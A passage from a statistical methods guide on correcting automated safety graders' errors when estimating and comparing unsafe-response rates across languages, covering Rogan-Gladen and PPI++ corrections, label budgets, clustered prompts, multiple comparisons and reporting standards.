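Sampling by type of prompt saves fewer labels. Kim considers two groups of responses of equal size, with ρ² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. If most of the labels go to the second group, 94 give the same precision as 200 human labels alone. By the same formula, labeling both groups at an equal rate would take 101 labels.

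### When the test set is too small

More human labels can't make up for a test set too small for the target margin. In Language B with n = 1,000, the flagged rate has a margin of 2.3 points. The Rogan-Gladen correction divides this by J = 0.70, which gives 3.3 points even if the tester knows Se and Sp exactly. For a target margin of three points, the denominator of the sample-size formula is therefore negative, and no value of m is large enough.

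| Test responses in Language B | Labels with Rogan-Gladen | Labels with PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No number is enough | 291 |
| 1,500 | 4,636 | 283 |
| 2,000 | 2,172 | 279 |
| 5,000 | 1,110 | 270 |
| 10,000 | 954 | 267 |

PPI++ avoids this problem because it multiplies the error in the flagged rate by at most 0.45 in Language B, while Rogan-Gladen multiplies it by 1.43. In Language A, Rogan-Gladen can reach three-point precision with 1,000 test responses, but it needs 286 labels instead of 150.

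Beyond a few thousand test responses, money is better spent on labels. *Decision-theoretic recruitment and validation planning for depression surveys* illustrates this with a fixed health-survey budget, where each invitation costs one unit and each validation participant costs five. The recommended plan has 21,708 invitations and 4,778 validation participants, 240 of them truly positive. An alternative at almost the same cost has 40,334 invitations but only 1,045 validation participants. The recommended plan reached the target precision in 53% of simulated surveys, and the alternative did so in 0.03%.

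Even the recommended plan missed its target nearly half the time because, like the formulas above, it was designed to reach the right precision on average. A tester who needs a margin of at most three points could plan for 2.5 instead, which raises the PPI++ figures from 112 to about 166 labels in A and from 270 to about 393 in B.

### When human labels alone are enough

In Language B, Rogan-Gladen needs almost three times as many labels as ignoring the grader. Lee and colleagues' condition for it to do better, when Se and Sp share a value q and both the test set and the random validation sample are large, is

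θ(1 − θ) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

This gives the earlier threshold of about 0.93 at θ = 10%.

Real graders rarely have equal sensitivity and specificity. Under the variance formula for unequal values, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80, as in Language B, would improve on human labels alone once its specificity reached about 0.96. A grader that never flagged a safe response would need a sensitivity of only 0.53 to do the same.

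In large samples, PPI++ with the best weight never needs more labels than the human-only estimate, but the saving can be too small to be worthwhile. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) concludes from simulations that a grader is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. Language B falls in between, at 0.31, where the grader saves about 30% of the labels. That seems worth having if the grader has already been run.

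Published examples can understate how many labels are needed. Lee and colleagues say that about 200 labels, half for correct answers and half for incorrect ones, give an interval less than 10 points wide for a grader that marks 30% of answers correct. With correct answers as the positive class, their grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It would mark 30% of answers correct even if all of them were wrong, so the corrected accuracy is zero, and truncating the interval at zero removes its lower half.

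Even then, their published code gives an interval from 0% to 13% with 200 labels, and narrowing it to 10 points takes about 360. If the grader marked 50% of answers correct, the corrected accuracy would be 33%, the interval would not be cut off at 0%, and narrowing it to 10 points would take about 880 labels.

### How far to trust the pilot

All these formulas depend on values the tester knows only roughly. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten responses of each kind, but they use it only to choose the split, where mistakes do little harm. Their procedure takes the total number of labels as an input, and ten responses of each kind are far too few to choose that total.

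Suppose a pilot in Language B has 50 random responses, of which 5 are unsafe and 45 are safe. On average the grader wrongly flags 4.5 of the safe ones, but in about one pilot in six it flags two or fewer. With two false flags, the estimated specificity is 0.956, though the true value is 0.90. If the pilot's other estimates are correct, the tester plans 451 labels for Rogan-Gladen and gets a margin of 4.3 points instead of 3. With PPI++, the tester plans 205 labels and gets a margin of 3.4 points. The grader would flag 12% of responses in the pilot and 17% in the test, but with only 50 pilot responses that difference would not look suspicious.

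Kim warns that overestimating ρ² in the pilot leads to too few human labels, and advises planning with a deliberately low ρ² or a range of values. A larger pilot also helps. With about 100 random labels per language, it would contain ten unsafe responses on average when θ is 10%. Those labels would be most of the 112 that PPI++ requires in Language A and a little over a third of the number it requires in Language B.

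The methods also become unreliable with too few labels. Arawjo's software does not report statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. In the simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Rogan-Gladen estimates were still considerably biased when only 20 of 2,000 responses had human labels.

### When unsafe responses are rare

If only 2% of responses are unsafe, a margin of three points is of little use because it is larger than the rate. The next table uses a margin of one point, with the same graders and 5,000 test responses. The figures for sampling by verdict include the minimum number of unflagged labels.

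| Method | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision-based, sampled by verdict | 337 | 419 |
| PPI++, random sample | 464 | 690 |
| Human labels alone | 753 | 753 |
| Rogan-Gladen, best split | 1,587 | No number is enough |

The grader helps less here even though its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. In B, 98 of every 114 flags are now false, and ρ² drops from 0.31 to 0.10. Rogan-Gladen would need more than 7,900 test responses in B; with fewer, no number of labels would be enough. Sampling by verdict is now the best choice in both languages.

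Estimating sensitivity is even harder. In Akinode and colleagues' human-labeled sample, about 55 of the 250 Igbo responses (22%) were jailbroken. If a grader caught 44 of these 55 unsafe responses, its estimated sensitivity would be 0.80, with a 95% interval from about 0.68 to 0.88. If the true unsafe rate were 2%, finding 55 unsafe responses would require labeling about 2,750 randomly chosen responses.

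The Igbo sample covers five models, and the unsafe responses are spread very unevenly among them:

| Model | Jailbroken responses in Igbo, of 50 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23 |
| Grok-3 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Grok-4 | 2 |

The sample provides almost no information about a grader's sensitivity on Grok-4's responses, and not much more about GPT-5.2's. Estimating sensitivity for a mostly safe model requires labeling many more of its responses or adding unsafe ones from elsewhere, which may be easier or harder to grade.

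An imprecise estimate of sensitivity has little effect on the corrected rate when unsafe responses are rare. With J = 0.70, a ten-point error in sensitivity shifts the Rogan-Gladen rate by about 3.1 points at the Igbo unsafe rate of 22%, but by 0.3 points at a rate of 2%. Finding out whether the grader misses a particular kind of harm still requires more unsafe examples.

### Repeated prompts

The 250 Igbo responses come from only 50 prompts, each given to five models, so they are not independent. The standard adjustment divides the number of labels by the design effect:

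design effect = 1 + (k − 1)r

where k is the number of labeled responses per prompt and r is the correlation between them. For PPI++ and Rogan-Gladen, the correlation that matters is the one left over after the correction, which may be lower than the correlation between the human labels.

| Correlation r | Design effect | 250 labels from 50 prompts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 250 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 179 |
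| 0.2 | 1.8 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 83 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 50 |

The sample size from the planning formula must be multiplied by the same factor. With five responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, PPI++ needs 810 labels in Language B instead of 270.

The sensitivity estimate can also become less precise when several responses come from the same prompt. Suppose the 55 unsafe Igbo responses came from 22 prompts, or 2.5 per prompt, and the grader's misses had a correlation of 0.5 within a prompt. The 55 responses would then give about as much information as 31 independent ones, and the margin of error on a sensitivity of 0.80 would grow from about 11 percentage points to 14.

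A cluster bootstrap, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, measures this loss of information only after the labeling is done. It is better to avoid the loss by labeling one response per prompt and using as many different prompts as possible. If that isn't practical, a pilot with several responses per prompt can give a rough estimate of r.

The problem doesn't arise for a single model with one response per prompt, but most of the labels are then unavailable. *TukaBench* has 50 human labels for each model in each language. With those labels alone, an estimate of GPT-4o's 46% jailbreak rate in Igbo would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

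### What the labels cost

At the $0.20 per judgment that Akinode and colleagues paid, a reference label from three annotators costs $0.60, and a margin of three points at θ = 10% costs:

| Method | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++, random sample | $67 | $162 |
| Rogan-Gladen, best split | $90 | $666 |
| Human labels alone | $230 | $230 |

These sums cover only the annotators' pay. Recruiting speakers, writing instructions and checking the work cost extra, and those costs hardly depend on the number of labels. Specialists who can judge medical or legal content would charge more. Using one annotator instead of three would cut these sums by two thirds, but the reference labels would contain more random mistakes.

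*TukaBench* paid $0.50 to post-edit each machine-translated prompt, so a new prompt with one labeled response costs $1.10. Five labeled responses to one prompt cost $3.50, or $0.70 each, but if their correlation is 0.5, they are worth only 1.7 independent responses, at $2.10 each. Labeling five responses per prompt costs less per independent response than labeling one only if the correlation is below about 0.14. If the test already has plenty of translated prompts, labeling a response to an unused prompt costs no more than labeling another response to the same one.

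Rogan-Gladen can cost less than PPI++ when a test covers several models, because it could use one set of labels for all of them. In Language B, PPI++ needs 270 new labels for each model, which cost $1,620 for ten models, while Rogan-Gladen would need 1,110 labels in total, which cost $666. Rogan-Gladen is cheaper for five or more models in Language B and for two or more in Language A.

Reusing the labels is risky without checking that the error rates are stable across models. In one simulation in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, and using the same error rates for both made the estimated difference between them less accurate than leaving it uncorrected.

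## Comparing corrected rates between languages and reporting the result

To compare a model's safety in two languages, a tester subtracts one corrected rate from the other. The difference is less certain than either rate. Correcting both languages with the same grader error rates makes the difference look more certain, but can make it less accurate than leaving both rates uncorrected.

### The corrected gap and its margin of error

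If the test and validation samples in the two languages are separate, the variances of the two corrected rates add up, so the standard error of the gap is

SE(gap) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Margins of error combine in the same way. With 1,000 test responses and 200 validation labels in each language, half of them on unsafe responses, the Rogan-Gladen margins are 3.6 points in Language A and 8.3 in Language B. The corrected gap is therefore 0 ± 9.1 points. Most of that margin comes from B, so extra labels in A would barely change it.

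| Method, with 200 labels per language | Gap (B − A) | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rates, uncorrected | +6.2 | ±3.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen, half of the labels on unsafe responses | 0 | ±9.1 |
| Rogan-Gladen, random sample | 0 | ±7.8 |
| Human labels alone, random sample | 0 | ±5.9 |
| PPI++, random sample | 0 | ±4.4 |

The uncorrected gap has the smallest margin and is the only wrong estimate in the table. The corrected intervals all include zero, but this does not show that the model is equally safe in both languages, because an interval from −9.1 to +9.1 is compatible with a large difference in either direction. The PPI++ interval lies entirely between −5 and +5, so it supports a claim that the gap is smaller than five points.

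When validation counts are small, the adjusted intervals that Lee and colleagues use are safer, but they are not symmetric. They run from 5.0% to 13.3% in A and from 0% to 17.4% in B. A common way to combine them uses the distance from each corrected rate to the relevant end of its interval. The lowest plausible gap (B minus A) uses the bottom of B's interval and the top of A's, which gives −√(10.0² + 3.3²), or −10.5 points. The highest uses the top of B's and the bottom of A's, which gives √(7.4² + 5.0²), or +8.9 points.

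For a ratio of rates, the calculation works better on the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is about √[(SE_A/θ_A)² + (SE_B/θ_B)²]. With PPI++, the ratio of B's rate to A's is 1.0, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.56. With Rogan-Gladen and the half-unsafe sample, the interval runs from 0.40 to 2.5, which is too wide to be very informative.

In an example from Arawjo, correction removed a significant difference that human scores did not support. A panel of six language models scored 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. The panel agreed reasonably well with human raters (weighted kappa of 0.66), but its scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). Trained raters' scores for all the same essays did not (p = 0.47). A PPI correction based on human scores for 30 essays per topic gave p = 0.31. Across 300 random draws of those 30 essays, the corrected test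 was significant 5% of the time, about the rate expected at the 5% level when there is no difference.

### Labels needed to detect a gap

In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, Chen, Guo and Li (2026) derive the number of labels needed to compare two groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap Δ at the 5% level, the variance of the estimated gap must be at most (Δ/2.80)², where 2.80 is 1.96 + 0.84. For a gap of five percentage points, the limit is 0.000319.

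With a very large test set, each language's variance is a constant V divided by its number of labels. The total is smallest when each language gets labels in proportion to √V, which gives

total labels = (√V_A + √V_B)² / (Δ/2.80)²

If both true rates are close to 10%, V for PPI++ is 0.025 in language A and 0.062 in language B, and the comparison requires about 520 labels, 200 in A and 320 in B. The rates can't both be close to 10% if there is a real five-point gap, so the table also shows the number of labels required when the true rate is 10% in A and 15% in B.

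| Method | Both rates near 10% | 10% in A, 15% in B |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++, random sample | 520 | 600 |
| Human labels alone | 1,130 | 1,360 |
| Rogan-Gladen, best split of safe and unsafe | 1,210 | 1,240 |

Rogan-Gladen and human labels alone require similar numbers of labels, and which requires fewer depends on the assumed rates. PPI++ requires less than half as many as either. If the gap were 2.5 points instead of 5, all three methods would require about four times as many labels.

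Giving both languages the same number of labels raises the PPI++ total only from 520 to 545, but it raises the Rogan-Gladen total from 1,210 to 1,430. Rogan-Gladen also needs a large test set, as it does for a single rate. If both rates are near 10% and the two test sets are independent, no number of labels is enough with fewer than about 1,300 test responses per language. With 5,000 responses per language, it needs about 1,630 labels.

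### When the same prompts appear in every language

Most multilingual tests translate one set of prompts into every language. A prompt that draws an unsafe response in one language is more likely to draw one in another, so the flagged rates tend to rise and fall together when the set of prompts changes. Some of that variation cancels out when one language's rate is subtracted from another's.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) provides data for estimating the strength of this effect. MGSM, a test of grade-school mathematics, has 250 problems in ten languages. Treating the ten versions of each problem as a group made the standard error of the average score 1.88 times as large as treating all 2,500 questions as independent. This implies an average correlation between languages of about 0.28, which increases the uncertainty of an average over languages but reduces the uncertainty of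 a difference between them.

The correlation between safety verdicts may be higher or lower. If it is 0.3 in the running example, pairing the prompts reduces the margin of error of the uncorrected gap from 3.0 to 2.5 points, but that of the Rogan-Gladen gap only from 9.1 to 8.8.

The improvement is small because only 19% of the corrected gap's variance comes from the test set. The rest comes from uncertainty about Se and Sp, which the tester measured on separate validation samples in A and B. Using the same test prompts doesn't make the errors in those samples cancel. Even an unlimited test set would leave a margin of 8.2 points.

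A cluster bootstrap preserves the pairing if it draws whole prompts, keeping each prompt's verdicts in every language together, and then recalculates the corrected gap. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) resamples this way to study whether language models can recognize unsolvable mathematics problems written in parallel English, French and Greek versions. Each of its 1,000 resamples used the same problems in all three languages. For one model, the English advantage over Greek was 3.8 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 6.5.

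In Arawjo's simulations, most bootstrap intervals were too narrow with fewer than 100 items. For paired yes-or-no data, no version of the bootstrap reached 95% coverage even with 100 items. The human-labeled sample in *TukaBench* has only 50 prompts.

Pairing helps much more if people also label the same prompts in both languages. Chen and colleagues give the variance for PPI++ with a large test set as

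Var(D) × [1 − Corr(D, G)²] / number of labeled prompts

Here D is the difference between the human labels on a prompt's two responses, and G is the difference between the grader's verdicts on them, counting unsafe as 1 and safe as 0. Suppose the human labels in A and B have a correlation of 0.5 and the grader's mistakes in one language are unrelated to its mistakes in the other. Detecting a five-point gap then takes about 195 prompts labeled in both languages, or 390 labels instead of 520. With human labels alone, the number of labels needed falls from 1,130 to about 565.

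This design takes no extra work, since the tester only has to draw one random list of prompts and use it for every language. Arawjo's software requires this design for paired comparisons, so an item with a human label in one condition must have one in all of them.

### Comparing many languages

Ten languages make 45 pairs. If the model were equally safe in all of them and the grader were perfect, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce two or three "significant" gaps on average.

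Holm's method limits the chance of even one false finding. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one less, and so on, never letting an adjusted value fall below the previous one. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) applied it to every pair of languages when comparing how well models' confidence matches their accuracy, and found that French did significantly better than every other language except English and Chinese.

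The adjustment should cover all the comparisons a tester makes, including those not reported. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalyzed the published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. Nine models form 36 pairs, eight of which are neighbors in the ranking. After Holm's adjustment for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbors were not significant, including one of 1.3 points.

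Comparing each language only with English reduces the number of comparisons from 45 to nine. Adjusted intervals are wider, as this table shows for Languages A and B if they were part of a ten-language test:

| Comparisons | PPI++ margin | Rogan-Gladen margin, half-unsafe sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.4 | ±9.1 |
| 9 (each language with English) | ±6.3 | ±12.8 |
| 45 (every pair) | ±7.4 | ±15.1 |

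In the design with nine comparisons, English should get more labels than any other language. Every gap is calculated from the corrected English rate, so an error in the grader's estimated specificity for English would shift all nine gaps in the same direction.

None of these adjustments corrects for grader error. The uncorrected 6.2-point gap between A and B has a p-value of about 0.00006. The strictest adjustment multiplies that by 45, which gives only 0.003, so the gap would remain significant even though the true gap is zero.

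A claim about non-English languages in general needs an interval that also reflects how much the average might change with a different set of languages. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), which compares how varied models' and people's responses are, computes such an interval for its pooled results by resampling languages first and then prompts within each language. A tester making a claim only about the ten tested languages can resample just the prompts within each language.

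### Borrowed error rates

Human labels in English are usually easier to get than labels in Yoruba or Telugu, so it is tempting to measure Se and Sp in one language and use them everywhere. In the running example, correcting Language B with A's error rates gives

θ̂_B = (0.17 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88 = 17.0%

A's own corrected rate is 10%, so the gap is 7.0 points. Correcting both languages with their average sensitivity and specificity gives a gap of 7.8 points. Both results are further from the true gap of zero than the uncorrected gap of 6.2 points.

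Sharing error rates always has this effect on the size of the gap. If both languages use the same Se and Sp, the specificity terms cancel in the subtraction and leave

corrected gap = (p_B − p_A) / J

If an imperfect grader does better than chance, J is between zero and one, so the correction can only widen the flagged gap. The correction assumes that the grader has shrunk a real difference and scales that difference back up. If the flagged gap came from unequal grader errors, the correction magnifies the effect of those errors.

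The shared correction also looks more precise, so choosing between the two analyses by interval width would favor the wrong one. With A's 200 labels, the shared correction gives a gap of 7.0 ± 3.5 points, compared with 0 ± 9.1 when each language has its own error rates.

The error in a single rate corrected with borrowed values is

[θ(Se_own − Se_borrowed) − (1 − θ)(Sp_own − Sp_borrowed)] / J_borrowed

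For Language B this is (−0.010 + 0.072)/0.88, or 7.0 points. Nearly all of it comes from specificity.

Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, warn that averaging corrections across tasks biases the results when the grader's errors differ between tasks. Their alternative uses labels from the other tasks only to learn how the grader's scores relate to human ones, then corrects each task with its own labels. They prove that this improves on PPI++ in large samples only if the relationship is nonlinear. A straight line can always fit the relationship when the grader gives only two verdicts, safe or unsafe, so the method offers no large-sample gain over PPI++ in that case, but it could help with a grader that scores responses from 1 to 5.

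*Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) corrects each average with its own labels, then pulls it partway back toward the value calculated from the predictions. This can reduce the typical error across many languages. But pulling the corrected rates in A and B a quarter of the way back to their flagged rates would restore about 1.6 points of the false gap.

### What sharing error rates did to real comparisons

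James Fiedler tests shared error rates in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. He compares models, but the same algebra applies to any two groups whose responses a grader might treat differently, including languages. The study doesn't show how large the differences between languages are.

In the simulations, one model's true accuracy was five points higher than the other's, and the grader's sensitivity equaled its specificity within each model. Fiedler first kept the difference in J between the models at 0.05 and varied J itself. Rogan-Gladen intervals based on shared error rates contained the true gap less than 95% of the time even when J was moderate, and did worse as J fell. Using separate error rates for each model removed much of the bias but left a lot of random error. PPI++ intervals, based on labels for each model, contained the true gap close to 95% of the time throughout.

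Fiedler then fixed J at 0.3 for one model and raised it for the other, and the bias of the shared correction grew steadily. Once J reached 0.6 for the second model, the shared correction had more bias and worse coverage than the uncorrected gap. These conditions favored the corrections because the simulated data matched their other assumptions.

The real data are Mistral Large's grades of answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to the MMLU-Pro questions. Fiedler treated Qwen as an existing model with human labels and Gemma as a new model without them, so the shared correction used Qwen's error rates for both. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

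| Subject | True gap | Uncorrected | Rogan-Gladen, shared rates | Rogan-Gladen, separate rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 (+5.6 to +12.8) | +20.8 (+12.2 to +31.9) | −7.3 (−29.1 to +12.2) | +4.4 (−4.9 to +13.3) |
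| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 (−1.4 to +6.4) | +12.6 (−7.1 to +37.4) | −13.0 (−45.7 to +24.5) | +1.1 (−7.7 to +10.3) |

In biology, the shared correction turned Gemma's true lead of 4.8 points into a deficit of 33 points, with an interval that excludes zero by a wide margin. The grader's J was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. The uncorrected gap of −12.7 points already had the wrong sign, and the shared correction divided it by 0.38, making it about two and a half times as large. A second grader, Gemma 4 31B, gave the same pattern, with a gap of −21.8 points after the shared correction.

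In all four subjects, the gap between languages was further from the true value after the shared correction than before it. Using separate error rates for each language avoided false certainty, but the intervals were too wide to be useful, especially in biology. This method also needed twice as many labels as the shared correction.

PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction and did best overall, though not in every subject. In biology it correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead by about ten points, and its interval misses the true value. Because J is so close to zero, PPI++ gives the grader almost no weight, so its estimate for Gemma (81%, against a true 77%) depends mainly on the labeled questions. Those questions were probably easier for Gemma than the unlabeled ones.

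Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J between the groups, with an interval. In biology the difference was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13, which was a clear warning against sharing error rates. In mathematics and engineering the interval included zero, yet the shared correction still produced confident wrong answers. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates.

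Equal values of J are not enough either. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, J was 0.60 for both systems and the true gap was zero, but the grader's results showed a 14-point gap. Correcting with shared error rates would widen it to 23 points. A tester should therefore compare Se and Sp separately.

### Reusing one language's error rates for another model

Reusing a grader's error rates on one model's responses for another model in the same language is more reasonable than reusing them for a different language. It still assumes that the grader treats both models' responses alike, which GPT-4.1 did not appear to do with Igbo responses from GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

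A small check on the new model can reveal a large mismatch in specificity, but it can't rule out a smaller one that would still distort the corrected rate. Suppose the original estimate of specificity in B came from 967 safe responses, and the tester labels 100 more from the new model. The margin of error on the difference between the two specificities is about 6.2 points. A difference that large would shift the corrected rate by 0.9 × 6.2/0.70, or 7.9 points.

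The gap between two languages may have a smaller error than the corrected rates themselves. If the new model's safe responses are harder to grade, and specificity is three points lower than expected in both A and B, the corrected rates are too high by 3.1 points in A and 3.9 points in B, but the gap is wrong by only 0.8 points. If specificity falls only in B, the gap is wrong by the full 3.9 points.

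Reusing estimates of the grader's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) for a new model is easiest to defend when the models are successive versions of one another and respond in a similar style. It is also safer when specificity is close to 1 for every model tested so far, since it has less room to vary. Collot and colleagues advise including responses from several models in the labeled set to capture model-specific biases. Labels from five models can at least show how much the error rates vary, but pooling them into a single Se and Sp would hide that variation.

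*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) offers a useful example of how to report grader errors. It divides 600 human-labeled responses by tested model and by type of harm, and gives the grader's false-positive and false-negative rates for each group, with intervals. A multilingual test could publish the same table for each language.

### Working backward from a published gap

Many published tests report flagged rates by language but no validation data. A reader can't correct these rates, but can calculate how much the grader's errors would have to differ between languages to explain the whole gap in flagged rates.

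If the true unsafe rate θ is the same in both languages, only the two grader-error terms of the flagged gap remain:

p_B − p_A = θ(Se_B − Se_A) − (1 − θ)(Sp_B − Sp_A)

A difference in specificity alone would explain the 6.2-point gap if Sp were 6.2/(1 − θ) points lower in B, and a difference in sensitivity alone would explain it if Se were 6.2/θ points higher in B.

| True unsafe rate in both languages | Specificity lower in B by | Or sensitivity higher in B by |
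|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.3 points | Impossible |
| 10% | 6.9 points | 62 points |
| 20% | 7.8 points | 31 points |

A specificity about seven points lower in B would be enough to explain the whole gap. That figure hardly depends on θ, which the reader doesn't know. The interval for the flagged gap starts at 3.2 points, so a specificity about 3.5 points lower in B would bring its lower end to zero and make the gap statistically insignificant.

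Whether a seven-point difference is plausible depends on the grader. The one in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Its specificity was only 0.62, so a seven-point difference between two languages would not be surprising. The benchmark's documentation warns that the grader's errors may not cancel in every comparison. If a grader had a specificity above 0.99 in several languages, the same explanation would be much less likely.

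A grader that does better than chance has a flagged rate of at least 1 − Sp, so specificity (Sp) is at least 0.89 in A and 0.83 in B.

A plot can show every combination of error rates in B that would erase the gap:

1. Choose plausible values of Se and Sp for Language A and calculate its corrected rate, θ_A.
2. Put B's sensitivity on the horizontal axis and its specificity on the vertical axis.
3. Draw the line Sp_B = 1 − (p_B − Se_B·θ_A)/(1 − θ_A). On this line the corrected gap is zero. Above it B is less safe than A, and below it B is safer.
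4. Repeat with other plausible values for A, which turns the line into a band.
5. Shade the region that contains plausible error rates for B, based on a pilot sample or on studies of similar graders.

The table gives points on three such lines for the running example, with A's sensitivity fixed at 0.90. Each entry is the specificity in B at which the gap disappears.

| Specificity assumed in A | θ_A | Se_B = 0.50 | Se_B = 0.70 | Se_B = 0.80 | Se_B = 0.90 |
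|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 7.9% | 0.858 | 0.876 | 0.884 | 0.893 |
| 0.98 | 10.0% | 0.867 | 0.889 | 0.900 | 0.911 |
| 0.99 | 11.0% | 0.871 | 0.896 | 0.908 | 0.920 |

If the shaded region lies entirely above the band, grader error can't explain the gap under those assumptions. If it lies entirely below, the order of the languages is probably reversed. If the band crosses the region, the published data aren't enough to tell which language is safer. The lines are nearly flat, so a reader with a limited budget would do better to measure B's specificity first. About 100 human labels on safe responses would narrow the plausible range more than any assumption about sensitivity.

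### What to report

A report should give flagged and corrected results side by side, with the error rates that connect them. For the running example, with Rogan-Gladen and 200 labels per language, the main table would look like this (95% intervals in parentheses):

| | Language A | Language B | Difference (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate | 10.8% (8.9 to 12.7) | 17.0% (14.7 to 19.3) | +6.2 points (+3.2 to +9.2) |
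| Sensitivity | 0.90 (0.83 to 0.94) | 0.80 (0.71 to 0.87) | −0.10 (−0.20 to 0.00) |
| Specificity | 0.98 (0.93 to 0.99) | 0.90 (0.83 to 0.94) | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |
| Youden's J | 0.88 (0.82 to 0.94) | 0.70 (0.60 to 0.80) | −0.18 (−0.30 to −0.06) |
| Corrected rate | 10.0% (6.4 to 13.6) | 10.0% (1.7 to 18.3) | 0.0 points (−9.1 to +9.1) |

The report should also include:

- **The grader:** its exact model version, prompt and score cutoff. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, found that changing only the wording of the grader's prompt could move a harmful-response rate by up to 24.2 points.
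- **The test set:** the number of prompts and responses in each language, whether the prompts are translations of one another, and how the rates count irrelevant or incoherent responses.
- **The sampling design:** whether the labeled responses are a random draw, fixed numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, or an enriched sample, and which models wrote them.
- **The label counts:** all four cells of the two-by-two table for each language, so that readers can apply another correction.
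- **The human labels:** how many people labeled each response, what they could see, how the project settled disagreements, and any check that standards were the same across languages. Arawjo adds that labels used to improve the grader's prompt must not also serve to validate it.
- **The correction:** the method, whether the tester chose it before seeing the results, any negative estimates before truncation, and any error rates taken from another model or language.
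- **The comparisons:** how many pairs of languages the tester compared and how the intervals or p-values allow for that.
- **What the intervals cover:** whether they include uncertainty from the test responses, the validation labels, the choice of prompts and repeated runs of the grader. The intervals in the table cover only the first two, and treat the human labels as correct.
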